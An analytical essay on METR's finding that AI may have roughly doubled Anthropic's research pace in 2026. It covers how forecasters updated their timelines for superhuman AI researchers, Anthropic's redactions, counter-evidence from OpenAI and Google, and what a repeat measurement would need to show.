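### Filtering a model on an observation

The AI Futures Project had published its previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026.

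The authors therefore ran a test on their own model. Each run draws a value for every uncertain parameter and produces a complete history, including the speed-up from AI in November 2026 and the date when SAR arrives. Lifland and colleagues kept the runs that matched the observed speed-up and discarded the rest:

P(SAR by date d, given a speed-up of about 1.7) = matching runs with SAR by d ÷ all matching runs

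The median date for SAR in the matching runs was February 2027. In the typical matching run, AI's research taste equalled that of a median human researcher by September 2026. This fits the table above, which shows that coding alone could hardly produce so large a speed-up. Runs in which AI has such good taste that early are close to SAR, because little further improvement is needed.

They then added a requirement that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2 times in May. This moved the SAR forecast later because, given the same speed-up in November, a higher starting point in May means slower growth in between.

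A simplified calculation shows the effect, assuming the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate. To grow from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it must double every 3.3 months. If it started at 0.1 instead, it would have to double every 2.1 months. The steeper path would reach a threefold speed-up about three months after November, and the gentler one about five months after. Runs that match only the November figure tend to follow the steeper path.

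Other methods gave somewhat later dates:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Model filtered on 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels reported by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

Taking these together, the authors moved their forecast for SAR to 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also estimated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August they had estimated that events overall were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario may therefore be too fast on most of its measures but too slow on the AI-driven speed-up, which drives its later chapters.

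Accepting only runs near 1.7 assumes that the measurement is correct. A forecaster who allowed for error would change their forecast less. Suppose AI is speeding up progress by either 1.2 or 1.7 times, and the forecaster gives the higher figure a 4% chance. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a fair guide to its errors, a reading of 1.7 is about two to eight times as likely when the true figure is 1.7 as when it is 1.2. The ratio depends on whether the range covers 80% or 95% of the probability. The forecaster's 4% would then rise to between 9% and 25%.

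There are good reasons to go further than that. METR's staff had also thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, so their estimate already allows for some scepticism, and the 4% came from a model that may be wrong. But if the model is wrong, its few matching runs may match for the wrong reason, which makes them a doubtful guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion.

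The assessment affected other forecasters too. Zvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel soon afterwards, predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Zvi changed his own forecast only a little. He thought that some of those surprised were now overreacting, and that many had not taken in what the companies were already saying. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR published.

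### How firm the doubling is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, in which case some of its later speed was a return to normal. At 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI would be making progress about 1.3 times as fast. That is the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, and it would not have called for such a large revision.

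The finding also concerns well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or language model can grade. Anthropic's index consists of such tasks, and developers can train models on them directly. A company could double its rate of progress on these tasks while progressing at the usual rate in deciding which research questions to pursue, a skill that SAR requires.

METR also lists reasons its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had risen further very recently, automation was continuing, and the index had at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. An average over the past year would also understate the current pace if progress was still speeding up.

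Outsiders can't weigh most of this evidence for themselves, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers have to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. The redacted material could strengthen the case for a doubling, as Zvi believes METR is implying, but METR's conclusion already takes it into account, so treating it as additional evidence would count it twice.

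Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would increase the risk by helping competitors go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

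Anthropic's earlier disclosures give some reason to want independent checks. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

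METR judged that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Forecasters who relied on the public report in August had reason to expect a smaller speed-up than people inside the company did.

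### Short tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam reaches the opposite conclusion from other companies' data. He attributes the gap between benchmarks and real work to a preference for clear-cut tasks that researchers can grade mechanically. He finds that the length of research task AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart predicts. If AI can reliably do only about 12 minutes of real research at a time, it seems unlikely to take over the whole process within a year.

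That is better evidence against SAR in 2027 than against a speed-up in 2026. People who check AI's work can benefit from AI that often fails. Suppose a task takes a researcher two hours, and setting up and checking an AI's attempt takes 15 minutes. If the AI succeeds half the time, the average time falls to 75 minutes, so the researcher works 1.6 times as fast. An automated laboratory with nobody to catch the failures would need AI that fails much less often.

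Naam also considers the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a great deal for the horizon at 80% success. If 15% of the tasks that staff give an AI cannot be done, perhaps because the AI lacks access to the right files, it has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no AI could reach 80%, however capable it was. Impossible tasks would affect the horizon at 50% success much less, and that horizon did rise quickly at OpenAI.

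Outsiders cannot easily test whether Anthropic is far ahead, because it has not published comparable data. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and wants AI companies to compete on transparency.

### Which forecasts the result counts against

Taken at face value, the result counts most against forecasts that AI would still have little effect on research in late 2026. These include the AI Futures Project's August forecast, Greenblatt's forecast, and the expectations of METR's staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland now agree, but the result surprised them both, so their agreement does not show that either was right before. Kokotajlo's model had given the result a somewhat higher probability than Lifland's, but still a very low one.

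The result also counts against the idea that a shortage of computing power for experiments already limits research so much that better coding hardly helps. It is weaker evidence against Erdil's forecast of 2045 for AI that can do any remote job, because he expects computing power to become the constraint only around 2030, and METR studied a company whose computing power was still growing. A slowdown would have been good evidence for his view, several years before he expects the constraint to appear.

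METR's estimate is partly consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's position. In the joint statement they accepted that AI would speed up research before strong AGI, though not dramatically. A doubling of overall progress is hard to reconcile with that qualification. But their main claims are about how slowly organisations adopt AI and about work that is hard to specify, neither of which METR's estimate covers.

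Faster progress also does not show that the feedback can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for that at a gain in research productivity of about 15% for each point on the ECI. Self-reported productivity tripled, from 4 to 12, in about six months. If Anthropic's models gained 25 to 30 points a year on a comparable scale, roughly twice the public trend, the tripling amounts to only 7% to 9% a point, much the same as before. Lifland and colleagues, however, infer that AI's effect on software research as a whole has been rising by a larger factor with each point than it used to. Both could be true if AI has begun to contribute ideas as well as labour, but the public evidence cannot confirm that it has.

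### What a second measurement would have to show

A single measurement shows how fast progress is but gives little evidence of whether it is speeding up. By May 2027, it should be possible to tell the leading explanations of METR's result apart. If the speed-up minus one keeps doubling every 3.3 months, AI progress will be about 3.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI has made a lasting but limited contribution, the speed-up will still be near 1.7. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, or had found a training method that other companies then copied, overall progress should gradually return towards its old rate.

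A repeat at the same company would avoid some of the problems with the original. Any error in the 2024–2025 baseline would affect both estimates by the same factor, so the change between them would be more reliable than either estimate. But the repeat would cover a shorter period. If models arrive at even intervals and their scores are equally noisy, a trend fitted to six months of scores is 2.8 times as uncertain as one fitted to a year, so METR would need other evidence of acceleration by May or would have to wait longer.

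Measurements at other companies would help to separate a general effect of AI from Anthropic's own history. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has improved during pretraining, and has urged other companies to do the same. That would allow the pace of pretraining to be compared across companies, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. *2027*, a post on the blog therandomarchivist, reports that Google's Sundar Pichai told investors in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. Pichai has an interest in making that claim, and it comes with no measurement that outsiders can compare with METR's.

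The most useful addition would be a set of open-ended research tasks that developers had not trained on, with people judging the results. If Anthropic's pace had doubled on those as well, it would be much harder to argue that the speed-up was limited to well-specified tasks. Forecasters would also have to state their predictions beforehand, including how they would treat a deliberate slowdown. If Anthropic chose to hold back its training in 2027, a lower reading would reflect that choice and would be little evidence about the strength of the feedback.
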